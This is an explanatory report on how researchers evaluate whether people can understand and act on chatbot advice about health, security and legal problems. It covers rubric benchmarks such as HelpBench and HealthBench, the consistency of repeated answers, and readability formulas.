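# Evaluating whether people can understand and act on AI advice

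## What it takes for advice to help someone

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about their health, money, online accounts and legal disputes. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. An accurate reply, one that makes true statements and recommends the right course, can still fail to help someone who cannot understand it, sees no reason to act on it or cannot carry it out. Researchers have begun to measure these failures as well as accuracy, with methods that range from counting the words in a sentence to recording what people do after getting advice.

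Suppose a retired bus driver finds that someone has changed the password on his email account and is writing to his friends to ask for money. He asks a chatbot what to do and gets twelve steps, all of them correct. A security expert marking the reply might find nothing wrong with it. The first step sends him to the provider's recovery page, and the second is to enter the code just texted to his recovery phone number, which he gave up two years ago. He could still get in through a computer he has used for the account before, but that option is in step nine. He closes the chat without reading that far, and the thief keeps the account.

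### From a correct answer to a benefit

For the reply to help the bus driver, the chatbot first had to learn enough about his situation. He didn't know that the old phone number mattered, and the chatbot didn't ask. The answer then had to be right for him, not only for most people with a hacked account. He had to understand it. Comprehension means what a reader has understood, which a test or a restatement in their own words can show. He also had to want to act. Motivation covers the reasons and confidence that lead a person to act on advice they have understood. Finally, he had to be able to act. Actionability is whether a person can tell what to do next and can do it with their own means and in their own situation. He got stuck at this last step, but one question about the phone number at the start would have prevented it.

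Last, he had to end up better off. Benefit is the difference between how a person fares with the advice and how they would have fared without it. If his daughter would have recovered the account that evening anyway, even a perfect reply would have helped him only a little. Researchers also look at follow-through, which is whether the person did what the advice recommended. People usually follow through if they want to and are able to, though they sometimes forget.

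Similar chains were described before chatbots existed. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, described the path from medical research to better health as a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, from a doctor hearing of the research to a patient keeping to the treatment. By their figures, clinicians and patients routinely follow no more than a third of evidence-based guideline recommendations, and patients' adherence to appropriate care averages no more than 50%. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises a similar scheme by the psychologist William McGuire, who split persuasion into twelve steps, each dependent on success at all the earlier ones. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* applies to doctors an aphorism credited to the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, which adds that people who do a thing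 once do not always do it again, as they must when the advice is to take a tablet every day.

Because each step counts only for people who got through the ones before it, the chance of a benefit is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(benefit) = P(model learns the situation) × P(answer is right | situation) × P(person understands | right) × P(wants to act | understands) × P(able to act | wants to) × P(better off | able to)

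The upright bar means "given that this step and every earlier one went well". The last factor also absorbs the people who meant to act and forgot. With round, invented numbers for 1,000 people, the product comes out like this:

| Step | Share who get through | Still on course, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns enough about the situation | 90% | 900 |
| The answer is right | 95% | 855 |
| The person understands it | 80% | 684 |
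| The person wants to act | 70% | 479 |
| The person is able to act | 70% | 335 |
| The person is better off | 90% | 302 |

So 95% accuracy leads to a success rate of only 30%, even though no single step goes very badly. Perfect accuracy would raise the success rate only to 32%, while increasing the share of people who are able to act from 70% to 90% would raise it to 39%.

Tests of language models often measure only the second row. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, drawn from Reddit posts that gave enough context for a model to answer in one turn. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it excludes people who leave out the crucial fact, as the bus driver did. A health trial at Oxford found that models that did well alone did much worse when members of the public consulted them.

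### Where the product misleads

The formula is mathematically exact if researchers measure each step among the people who passed all the earlier ones. It can be wrong when the factors come from separate studies of different people. Suppose half of all users have a 90% chance of wanting to act and a 90% chance of being able to, while the other half have a 50% chance of each. Both averages are 70%, and multiplying them gives 49%. The true share who get through both steps is 53%, because the users who are more likely to want to act are also more likely to be able to. More importantly, the averages don't show that 81% of the first half get through both steps, compared with 25% of the second half.

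The steps also affect one another. A longer answer can be more complete but harder to take in. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect their users over time, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. Poor reasoning can therefore make people less motivated to follow advice, which protects them if the advice is bad but can stop them from benefiting if it is good. People can also return to earlier steps during a conversation. Someone who gets lost can ask again, and the bus driver could have typed that he no longer had the phone.

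Some people seek advice without wanting to act on it. Meiklejohn and colleagues distinguish requests for guidance, where someone asks what to do, from requests for "sensemaking", where someone wants to understand what is going on. People in the second group may benefit as soon as they understand.

The formula's most serious omission is harm. It scores a wrong answer as zero, the same as no answer, but a wrong answer can hurt the person who follows it. The British consumer organisation Which? found in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* that Google's Gemini told people to withhold money from a builder who did a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Even sound advice can be dangerous in the wrong setting. New York University's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* gives the example of a domestic abuse victim who changes a setting on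 a device the abuser controls, which could reveal the victim's intentions and provoke retaliation. It proposes that evaluators ask what happens if the user follows the advice.

In the invented example, the 145 people who dropped out in the first two rows of the table still got an answer, but it was either incorrect or wrong for their situation. If they understand it, want to act on it and are able to at the same rates as everyone else, about 57 of them will carry it out. If each of those people loses five times what a successful user gains, the losses come to about 285 units against gains of 302, and the advice gives the group as a whole almost no net benefit. Clearer wording and more encouragement would increase both the gains and the losses, so improving the later steps does not make accuracy less important.

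### How many people ask

The best figures on use are for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that in June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including 25% who used them to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% who used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Four months earlier, in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 20% said they used chatbots to get medical advice. Use may have grown in between, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, since someone who asks about a lab result may not think of that as medical advice. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million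 people worldwide brought healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day in January 2026.

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports on a British survey of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with the dispute, and among 18- to 24-year-olds the share was 26%. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone, so it is hard to attribute a good or bad result to the chatbot.

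Other British surveys cover a wider range of problems. In September 2025, Which? found that 19% of UK adults always or often relied on AI for medical advice and 12% for legal advice, while 17% relied on it for financial advice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. In the *Public Engagement Survey* run for DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, 47% named easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI, but 74% worried that the information might be inaccurate.

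Demand for help with digital security is harder to count. Meiklejohn and colleagues drew their questions from a collection of three million Reddit posts about privacy, safety and security, written between 2021 and 2024. The size of the collection suggests that a great many people have such problems, but it doesn't show how many now ask a chatbot about them.

### Literacy

How much an answer helps someone depends partly on their literacy, which is skill in finding, understanding and using written information. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines it similarly and includes the ability to evaluate what one reads. Health, digital and legal literacy are this skill applied to particular fields. A person uses health literacy to work out from a leaflet whether two medicines are safe together. They use digital literacy to tell a real sign-in page from a fake one,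 and legal literacy to see that a letter from a landlord sets a deadline. Someone can be strong in one and weak in another. One participant in the JUSTICE study gave the chatbot an email from their own lawyer and asked it to put the email into "normal person language".

The latest international figures, which cover general literacy, come from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% scored at or below Level 1, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and find information on a single page when the question points fairly directly to it. The 9% of adults below Level 1 can manage single sentences and very short, simple paragraphs. Neither group can reliably follow a twelve-step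 reply in which step nine replaces step two.

The same survey tested "adaptive problem solving", the ability to reach a goal when the method is not obvious and circumstances change. On this test, 29% scored at or below Level 1, where people can solve problems with simple solutions of a few steps. This ability may be closer than reading skill to what the bus driver needed. The OECD found that 31% of adults had low literacy or low numeracy. The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile.

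The survey leaves out people over 65. Because 55- to 65-year-olds scored below younger adults, the low-skilled share of all adults is probably higher. The survey also counts some recent immigrants as low-skilled because they could not take the test in the local language, though a chatbot may be able to answer them in their own language. Chatbot users also differ from the general population. Pew Research Center found that 44% of US college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high-school education or less, though KFF found much smaller differences by education in monthly use.

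### Text scores, ratings and outcomes

Researchers measure the steps in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

A text score is based on the answer alone. The most common one is readability, which a program calculates from the length of sentences and words. It is easy to compute, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. But the score doesn't depend on who is reading. "Enter the code we sent to your phone" is very readable, yet the bus driver could do nothing with it.

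A rating is a judgment of an answer. The judge may be an expert, a member of the public or another language model, and often uses a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The consumer group Which? had its experts rate 228 answers from six AI tools for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and the overall scores ranged from 55 to 71 out of 100. Ratings can also cover the later steps of the chain. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice to people in difficult circumstances, uses a language model to score whether an answer shows a grasp of the user's unstated situation, whether that user could physically and legally follow the advice, and what harm it might cause. These are the right criteria, but the scores are still predictions about a person nobody has observed. Users give ratings too. Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% told Pew Research Center that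 the information is extremely or very helpful, but their opinion doesn't show whether their health improved.

An outcome is a result for the user, such as a correct answer on a comprehension test, a decision, a changed password or a recovered account. People can prefer one source of advice even when it doesn't lead to a different outcome. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or got no advice, and then made a decision with real money at stake. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ across the three groups. The two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amounts, about £36 on average, so it is unsurprising that their groups gave similar amounts. It is more informative that people who got no advice also gave about the same. A donation depends on values and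 has no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to a hacked account or chest pain, where advice can supply a fact the person lacks.

Outcomes take longer to collect than ratings, and for many problems nobody has them yet. JUSTICE contains conversations that 77 people had with chatbots about real legal problems, but it does not yet include data on whether they acted on the replies. Follow-up interviews are planned to collect this.

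## Scoring facts and delivery separately

Researchers who have no outcomes to study usually rely on ratings, which depend on what the rubric includes. A rubric that lists only facts would give the bus driver's twelve-step reply full marks. Some rubrics therefore also score delivery, meaning an answer's order, length, number of steps and tone. Meiklejohn and colleagues scored both facts and delivery in HelpBench, their set of 450 security questions, and published a fully marked example, so anyone can check how much each part adds to a score.

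### From question to score

HelpBench has 50 questions on each of nine topics, which include lost accounts, scams, malware and harassment. The researchers reworded every Reddit post to read like a message to a chatbot. One of them then drafted factual criteria for each question, using their own tests, companies' support pages and sometimes a first draft from a language model. A second expert in the topic checked the criteria and often changed them heavily.

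Each criterion is worth one, two, three or five points, with no partial credit. An answer earns points for including what the positive criteria describe and for leaving out what the negative criteria describe, such as a common misconception. Its score is the points earned divided by the points available. For example, one question is how a bridge, an unlisted entry point to the anonymity network Tor, can hide someone's use of Tor when a government could ask for bridges too. An answer earns five points for conveying that a full list of bridges is hard to put together, and another five for not claiming that bridges fail to hide the use of Tor.

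The factual criteria differ from question to question, but the researchers added the same delivery criteria to every rubric. They drew these from earlier work on tone, simplicity and relevance, and from faults they had seen in models' answers, such as overwhelming a person who is already stressed.

The team collected 40,500 answers, five to each question from each of 18 models. This was too many to mark by hand, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an auto-rater, a language model that applies a rubric in place of a human rater. Given the question, the answer and the rubric, it judged whether the answer met each criterion and gave a brief reason. To check the auto-rater, the researchers marked one answer per question themselves. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96 on facts and 0.78 on delivery, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Squaring these figures shows that the auto-rater's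 marks account for about 92% of the variation in the researchers' marks on facts, but only 61% on delivery.

Both correlations may be slightly inflated, because the researchers revised the auto-rater's instructions until the match with their own marks stopped improving. A correlation also stays the same if a rater always scores ten points too high.

### A reassuring answer about deleted files

One person in HelpBench works with sensitive files and wants to delete them beyond recovery. They move the files into an encrypted vault made with the program Cryptomator, lock it, remove the password from their password manager and run a shredding tool over the whole vault. They ask whether all this is necessary, or whether deleting a file inside the vault would be enough.

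The routine is flawed because moving a file into the vault deletes the original in the ordinary way, and recovery software may be able to restore it. Shredding the encrypted copy doesn't affect the deleted original.

The sample answer called the routine "thorough" and "reasonable" and never mentioned the original. It did correctly state that deleting a file inside the vault is already quite secure. The researchers' marks were as follows, with the criteria shortened:

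| Criterion | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Include: the method is not completely effective | 5 | 0 |
| Avoid: the method is secure | 5 | 0 |
| Include: moving a file into the vault may leave a recoverable original | 5 | 0 |
| Include: files on the ordinary disk need secure erasing | 2 | 0 |
| Include: only data that is always stored encrypted is sure to be unrecoverable | 2 | 0 |
| Include: deleting inside the vault is already secure | 5 | 5 |
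| Include: Cryptomator encrypts files before writing them to disk | 3 | 3 |
| Avoid: the shredding step is necessary | 3 | 3 |
| **Facts** | **30** | **11** |
| Include: the most important information comes at the beginning | 3 | 3 |
| Avoid: more information than the question warrants | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid: more action items than the question warrants | 3 | 3 |
| Avoid: unprofessional writing | 1 | 1 |
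| Avoid: overly imperative language | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid: overstating how well or badly something works | 2 | 2 |
| **Delivery** | **13** | **13** |
| **Total** | **43** | **24** |

The total of 24 out of 43, or 55.8%, suggests a mediocre answer. The subtotals are 37% on facts and 100% on delivery, which suggests a well-presented wrong one. Someone who trusted it would go on leaving recoverable copies of sensitive files on their disk. The pooled score is just a weighted average of the two:

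pooled score = (30/43) × 37% + (13/43) × 100% ≈ 56%

A very different answer could also score 24 out of 43. Suppose it explained that the routine leaves a recoverable original and that deleting inside the vault is secure, and made neither of the listed errors. It would earn 23 of the 30 factual points. Suppose it also buried this explanation under a long, bossy list of extra tasks with exaggerated claims for each, and so earned only one delivery point, for professional writing. A patient reader could use this second answer to fix the problem, but nobody could use the first, because it doesn't contain the information they need.

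Under the auto-rater's instructions, an answer earns the three points for putting the key information first if its opening contains either all the main correct statements or any one of the main errors. The sample answer earned them by opening with its worst mistake, calling the method thorough. This makes some sense if the aim is to measure order separately from truth, since the reader did learn the answer's verdict at once. But once the points go into a single total, an answer scores higher for a prominent error than for a buried one, even though the prominent error is probably worse for the reader.

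The delivery marks are also debatable. The answer contained four bulleted lists, with remarks on solid-state drives and modern file systems, and another expert could easily have deducted the two points for excess information. Such disagreements help explain why the auto-rater matched the experts less closely on delivery.

### How delivery changed the ranking

The 18 models averaged 82% in HelpBench, but 14% of answers scored below 65%. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe this as roughly one in ten, though it is closer to one in seven. The share ranged from 7% for OpenAI's GPT 5.0, the best model overall, to 36% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. On 7% of the questions, every model averaged below 65%, so switching to another chatbot would not have helped. Models did best on scams, averaging 88%, and worst on moderation tools such as reporting or removing content, averaging 77%.

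The researchers also published separate results for each type of criterion. Six of the models show how much the split matters:

| Model | Overall score | Positive factual criteria met | Negative factual criteria met | Key information first | Negative delivery criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | 87% | 85% | 7% | 82% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 82% | 9% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 87% | 8% | 92% | 27% |
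| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83% | 88% | 7% | 91% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 83% | 89% | 9% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 | 67% | 83% | 12% | 92% | 86% |

GPT 5.0 came first overall, although only GPT 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were worse at putting the key information first. GPT 5.0 made up for this by avoiding other delivery faults, such as excess information and too many steps. It was good on facts but not the best. Qwen 3.6 Plus included more of the facts the experts wanted and made about as few of the errors they had listed, but it finished four points behind overall.

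The overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3 are 17 points apart. If the average rubric has about the same mix of points as the file-deletion one, both models got about 84% of the factual points, and nearly all of the gap comes from delivery. By the same calculation, about 12 of the 16 points between Qwen 3 and its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, come from fewer delivery faults. The main change was in how the model wrote, so someone who saw only the overall scores might overestimate how much Alibaba had taught it about security.

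That might be a large or small improvement for users, because the researchers chose the delivery criteria and their points without testing them on users. They acknowledge that experts and other people may disagree about which tone, structure and delivery are helpful, and they call for user tests to find out how much each criterion should count. Changing the points could change the ranking. With the file-deletion rubric's mix of points, cutting delivery from 13 points to about 5 would bring Qwen 3.6 Plus level with GPT 5.0. Reporting the two subtotals avoids this problem, because readers who think delivery matters more or less than the experts did can weigh them differently.

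### Dangerous and costly advice

The most serious failures in HelpBench involved people at risk from someone they knew. When a user asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that suddenly removing it could provoke an abuser to violence. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". In a stalking case, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation.

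Other answers asked too much of the user. One model told a person who suspected malware that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Another answer advised someone who wanted more privacy in their payment apps to open an account at a different bank. A third gave a user who had lost an account the name and email address of the platform's "VP of Global Operations", which might work once but would stop working if a chatbot gave it to everyone. Most models also used emotional words such as "stressful" and "exhausting" when answering a neutral question about a hypothetical case of harassment.

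The rubrics catch some of these faults better than others. An answer loses three points for excess action items even if every item is useful. The auto-rater's instructions give the example of telling a harassed person to collect detailed evidence, block the accounts, report them to several platforms, contact the police, find a lawyer and approach support groups. Throwing away a laptop, by contrast, is a single short step. No delivery criterion mentions money, so an answer that suggests it may lose no points unless an expert foresaw the suggestion and wrote a factual criterion against it. Checklists for actionability, which other researchers use, are better suited to this kind of fault.

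The scores also don't fully reflect how dangerous an error is. An error on any one criterion loses at most five points, whether it leaves a file recoverable or puts someone within reach of a violent partner. An answer with one disastrous mistake and no others would still score 88% on a 43-point rubric, above the best model's average.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench, a large rubric-based test for medicine, in May 2025, a year before HelpBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation, and these can include delivery as well as facts. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives avoiding technical jargon as an example.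 A doctor can therefore ask for plain words in a conversation where the patient needs them, whereas HelpBench applies the same delivery criteria to an anxious beginner and a Tor enthusiast.

HealthBench has five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Communication quality includes length and level of detail, so it is the closest match to delivery in HelpBench. Evaluators can use the axes to report delivery separately, although the headline score combines all five.

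The two benchmarks also treat errors differently. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, HealthBench criteria carry positive or negative points, and an answer that meets a negative criterion loses points. In HelpBench it fails to gain them. Let P and N be the points available for positive and negative criteria, and let p and n be the points attached to those the answer meets:

HelpBench score = (p + N − n) / (P + N)

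HealthBench score = (p − n) / P

In the file-deletion example, P is 25, N is 18, p is 11 and n is 5. With the same individual marks, the answer scores 56% by HelpBench's rule and 24% by HealthBench's. A blank page would score 42% by HelpBench's rule, because it contains no errors, and zero by HealthBench's. For the Tor question, which has fewer factual criteria, a blank page would score 53% by HelpBench's rule if the delivery criteria carry the same points. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose HelpBench's rule to keep every score between 0 and 1, and both rules rank answers to any single question in the same order. But HelpBench's scores look higher. Its 65% line equals 40% by HealthBench's rule on the file-deletion question, so an answer just above the line may still lack most of what the user needs.

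*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them. This could make the factual criteria easier to defend, but clinical evidence about a treatment doesn't show how many steps a worried patient can take in.

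Another objection is that, with averaging, an answer can collect scattered points and still omit a safety check on which everything else depends. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 yes-or-no criteria and awarded no credit to an answer that met fewer than ten. From ten upward, credit rises with each criterion met. An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero instead of the 30% it would get by simple averaging, and one that meets 15 scores 29% instead of 50%. The 11 models tested scored 40–52% by simple averaging and 18–33% with the threshold.

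Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at ten criteria because doctors met roughly that many. In a sample of 285 cases, doctors' answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, which was lower than the average for every model tested. It seems unlikely that all 11 models give better medical advice than these doctors. Doctors probably leave out a great deal they consider obvious or secondary, and lose marks for it on a long checklist. The threshold also gives every criterion equal weight, so an answer could reach ten without meeting the most important one. It still combines facts with delivery, because some of the 30 criteria cover communication.

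HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, came out in April 2026 and tests answers to clinicians instead of patients. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. This benchmark does correct for length, taking off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 6,000 characters loses nearly 12 points. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which reports the adjusted scores, response length can influence automated marking. The penalty should stop models from gaining points merely by writing more, but the same rate wouldn't necessarily suit the public, because a clinician may have use for detail that would overwhelm a patient.

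*MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical AI system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports that the benchmark's reference code passes only the last message to the model in the 115 of 525 cases where the clinician sends a follow-up. The model can then lose points for leaving out details that it never received. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark sells models tested on it.

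OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for ordinary people's conversations about mental health, which the company built with more than 80 licensed experts and added in September 2026. The company has said that health answers should be understandable, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI assesses communication quality with rubrics developed by physicians. Such rubrics give a doctor's opinion of whether an answer is clear, which can't replace a test of what patients understood.

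*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, scores delivery separately. An auto-rater reads the whole conversation and gives one score from 1 to 5 for brevity, clarity, suitable length and neutral tone. Because the score covers the whole conversation, an assistant can explain one thing at a time without losing points for an incomplete first reply. The lowest score applies to answers so wordy that they obscure key information or so short that they seem dismissive. This handles length more sensibly than a fixed penalty, though the auto-rater has to judge how much is too much.

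### When the same question gets different answers

HelpBench asked every question five times and averaged the scores, but a person with a hacked account normally asks once. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how much repeated answers differ. They found 14,727 messages about security and privacy in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. From these they chose 270 that asked for advice, 30 in each of nine categories, and put each to five models ten times.

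For every message, two language models drafted checklists of what a good response should contain, and two researchers merged and corrected them. Three language models then used the final checklist to score each response from 1 to 10. The team averaged the three scores because some of the models favoured their own answers. A score of 7 means the response is good but could be improved.

GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 on 98% of the messages, Gemini 3.1 on 94% and Claude 4.7 on 91%. The two models with downloadable weights did worse. Qwen 3 averaged at least 7 on 77% and Meta's Llama 4 on 47%. Many of the poor responses were to questions that depend on one precise fact. Llama 4, for example, wrongly claimed that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts. It also misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

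To measure consistency, Kim and colleagues used the scoring models to pick out the sentences in each response that were relevant to the checklist. Each message had ten responses, which made 45 pairs. Another program compared the selected sentences in each pair and estimated how far they supported each other. The researchers counted a message as consistently answered if the average over its pairs was above 0.5. Llama 4 answered 97.4% of messages consistently, GPT 5.5 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 94.4%, Claude 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. Llama 4 was the most consistent model but also the worst. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistency is only useful if the answers are good.

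Two responses to the same question could both score highly and still differ in content. Someone asked whether a website must be safe because its address uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection. According to one response from Claude 4.7, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and proof that the site controls its domain name. According to another, it guarantees only encryption. Both responses scored at least 9. The contradiction would do little damage, because both included a warning that a scam site can use HTTPS too. A difference between two high-scoring responses from Gemini 3.1 could matter more. The user asked for the recommended access settings for files on the Linux operating system, and only one response added that private files need stricter settings. A user with private files who got the other response might have left them readable by anyone with an account on the same computer.

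The 0.5 line is also fairly lenient. Suppose seven of the ten responses tell the user to do one thing and three tell them to do the opposite, and each pair scores 1 if it agrees and 0 if it conflicts. Of the 45 pairs, 24 agree, so the average is 0.53 and the message passes, even though three users in ten would get the opposite advice from the rest. Real scores are less clear-cut, but a message that passes can still have a substantial minority of conflicting responses.

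For someone who asks only once, the quality of the worst of several answers would be more useful to know than the average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower than the average. In HelpBench, answer quality tended to depend more on chance in topics where models scored lower, with a correlation of −0.73 between a topic's average score and the spread of its scores.

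### What a content checklist leaves out

Nearly all the items in Kim and colleagues' checklists concern content. The published examples have between 8 and 11 items, usually including one on whether the response is clear or well organised. One user asked whether phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, commonly use addresses like "paypal.com.loginasdfhk.com". Under the checklist, the response should say yes, explain which part of the address counts, give the technical name of the trick, compare the address with genuine PayPal ones, offer practical advice and mention other phishing techniques. The final item is that the response should be concise.

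A two-sentence reply could explain that the real site is "loginasdfhk.com" and that the user should not type a password there. This would protect the user completely but miss several rubric items. A reply that covered every item would be several times longer, and HelpBench's auto-rater would probably mark it down for giving more information than the question warranted. Training a model on one of these rubrics could therefore lower its score on the other. Only a test with users could show which reply is better for them, and the result may depend on whether they want to deal with one suspicious email or learn to recognise others.

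Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the quality of the checklists, and that a response gets no credit for a useful statement the checklist lacks. Checklists usually include an item against false or misleading statements, but a response can be entirely true and still put the only useful step ninth in a list.

Adding delivery criteria helps with that, but less than one might expect. Suppose HelpBench's auto-rater gave the reply to the bus driver every factual point on a 43-point rubric, but deducted eight points for burying the key step, giving too much information and listing too many actions. The reply would score 81%, almost exactly the average for all models. With separate scores, it would get 100% on facts and 38% on delivery, so a developer would at least know what to fix. Neither score would reflect that the driver no longer had the phone.

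## Whether the reader understands the answer

A rubric can't show what a reader has understood. Testing readers' understanding takes time and willing participants, so many studies of chatbot answers calculate a readability score instead.

### How readability formulas work

The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the American school grade a reader must have reached to follow a text:

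grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The US National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association recommend that patient materials stay at or below a sixth-grade reading level (about age eleven), according to *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*.

Here are two pieces of advice for the bus driver with the hacked email account. One is vague: "Get back into your account as soon as you can. Then make sure no one else can get in." The other is specific: "Open the account recovery page on a computer you have used for this email account before. Select the option for people who cannot receive a code by telephone."

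| Advice | Sentences | Words | Syllables | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 19 | 21 | 0.39 × 9.5 + 11.8 × 1.105 − 15.59 | 1.2 |
| Specific | 2 | 28 | 45 | 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 1.607 − 15.59 | 8.8 |

By this measure, a six-year-old could read the vague advice, but it only tells the driver to do what he is already trying to do. The specific advice includes the step that would get him back in, but it scores well above the recommended grade level. Replacing "telephone" with "phone" would lower its grade to 8.0, even though almost everyone who knows one word would understand the other.

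Another formula, SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), counts words of three or more syllables. In the specific advice, these are "recovery", "computer" and "telephone". *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Cancer Patient Education* notes that SMOG may suit medical texts better when the aim is a higher standard of comprehension. The Dale-Chall formula checks words against a list of familiar ones, so a short but rare word can raise the score.

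Which text looks easier can depend on the readability formula. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical texts simplified by people with versions by two language models, Mistral and Qwen. The human versions were the hardest by Flesch-Kincaid, at grade 12.7 against 11.8 and 11.5, but the easiest by Dale-Chall, at 9.4 against 12.3 and 12.4.

All these formulas ignore the sense in which a word is used and the order of the sentences. "Use a Tor bridge" has four one-syllable words, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is below zero, and a formula based on a list of familiar words would count "bridge" as familiar, though few people know its technical meaning. If the two sentences of the specific advice were swapped, the driver would have to choose an option on a page he hasn't opened, but every score would stay the same.

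Readability formulas also don't measure whether a text supplies the background a reader needs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. The summary described the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease" and explained why scientists wanted a new test. Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most formulas put it at college level or higher. Deleting the explanation would make the text harder to follow, but the long medical name would remain and the score would change little.

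### Scores compared with readers' judgments

In *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice* (2018), Redmiles, Morales and colleagues scored 1,878 online documents using Flesch Reading Ease. This measure has the same two inputs as the grade formula but runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier texts. The researchers found 989 of the documents through web searches written by members of the public. The other 889 came from sites that security experts, university IT staff and librarians recommended.

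The documents' average readability score was 48.7, and only 22% reached 60, where the "Standard" band begins. Chapters from well-known books averaged 68. Pages from the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security averaged about 31, similar to a scientific journal article, so people who went to an official source for help often got the hardest text to read.

Redmiles and colleagues also recruited 400 people to rate how easy 18 of the documents were to understand. For the nine documents from web searches, the ratings correlated strongly with the formula (r = 0.79). For the nine that experts recommended, the correlation was not significant until the researchers removed one outlier, after which it was 0.56. They suspect that the expert-recommended pages contain more bullet points and other structure that the formula ignores. This is plausible, but with only nine documents in each group, one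 outlier can change the result.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the formulas. Cachola and colleagues compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, so it accounted for under 3% of their variation. Dale-Chall was the best formula, at 0.37. Five language models did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56, although these figures come from the best of three sets of instructions. Unlike a formula's score, a model's rating can reflect whether a text explains its terms.

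People can misjudge how well they understood an answer. In *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*, Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 231 patients at a German hospital put their own questions to a GPT-4 voice chatbot. The answers averaged 43 on the German version of Flesch Reading Ease, a score that indicates difficult text, but 88% of patients agreed that they had understood them well. Readability scores were unrelated to the patients' ratings. Speech may have made long sentences easier to follow, and patients who knew their own condition may not have needed simple words. Patients may also have overestimated how much they understood, which the researchers did not test.

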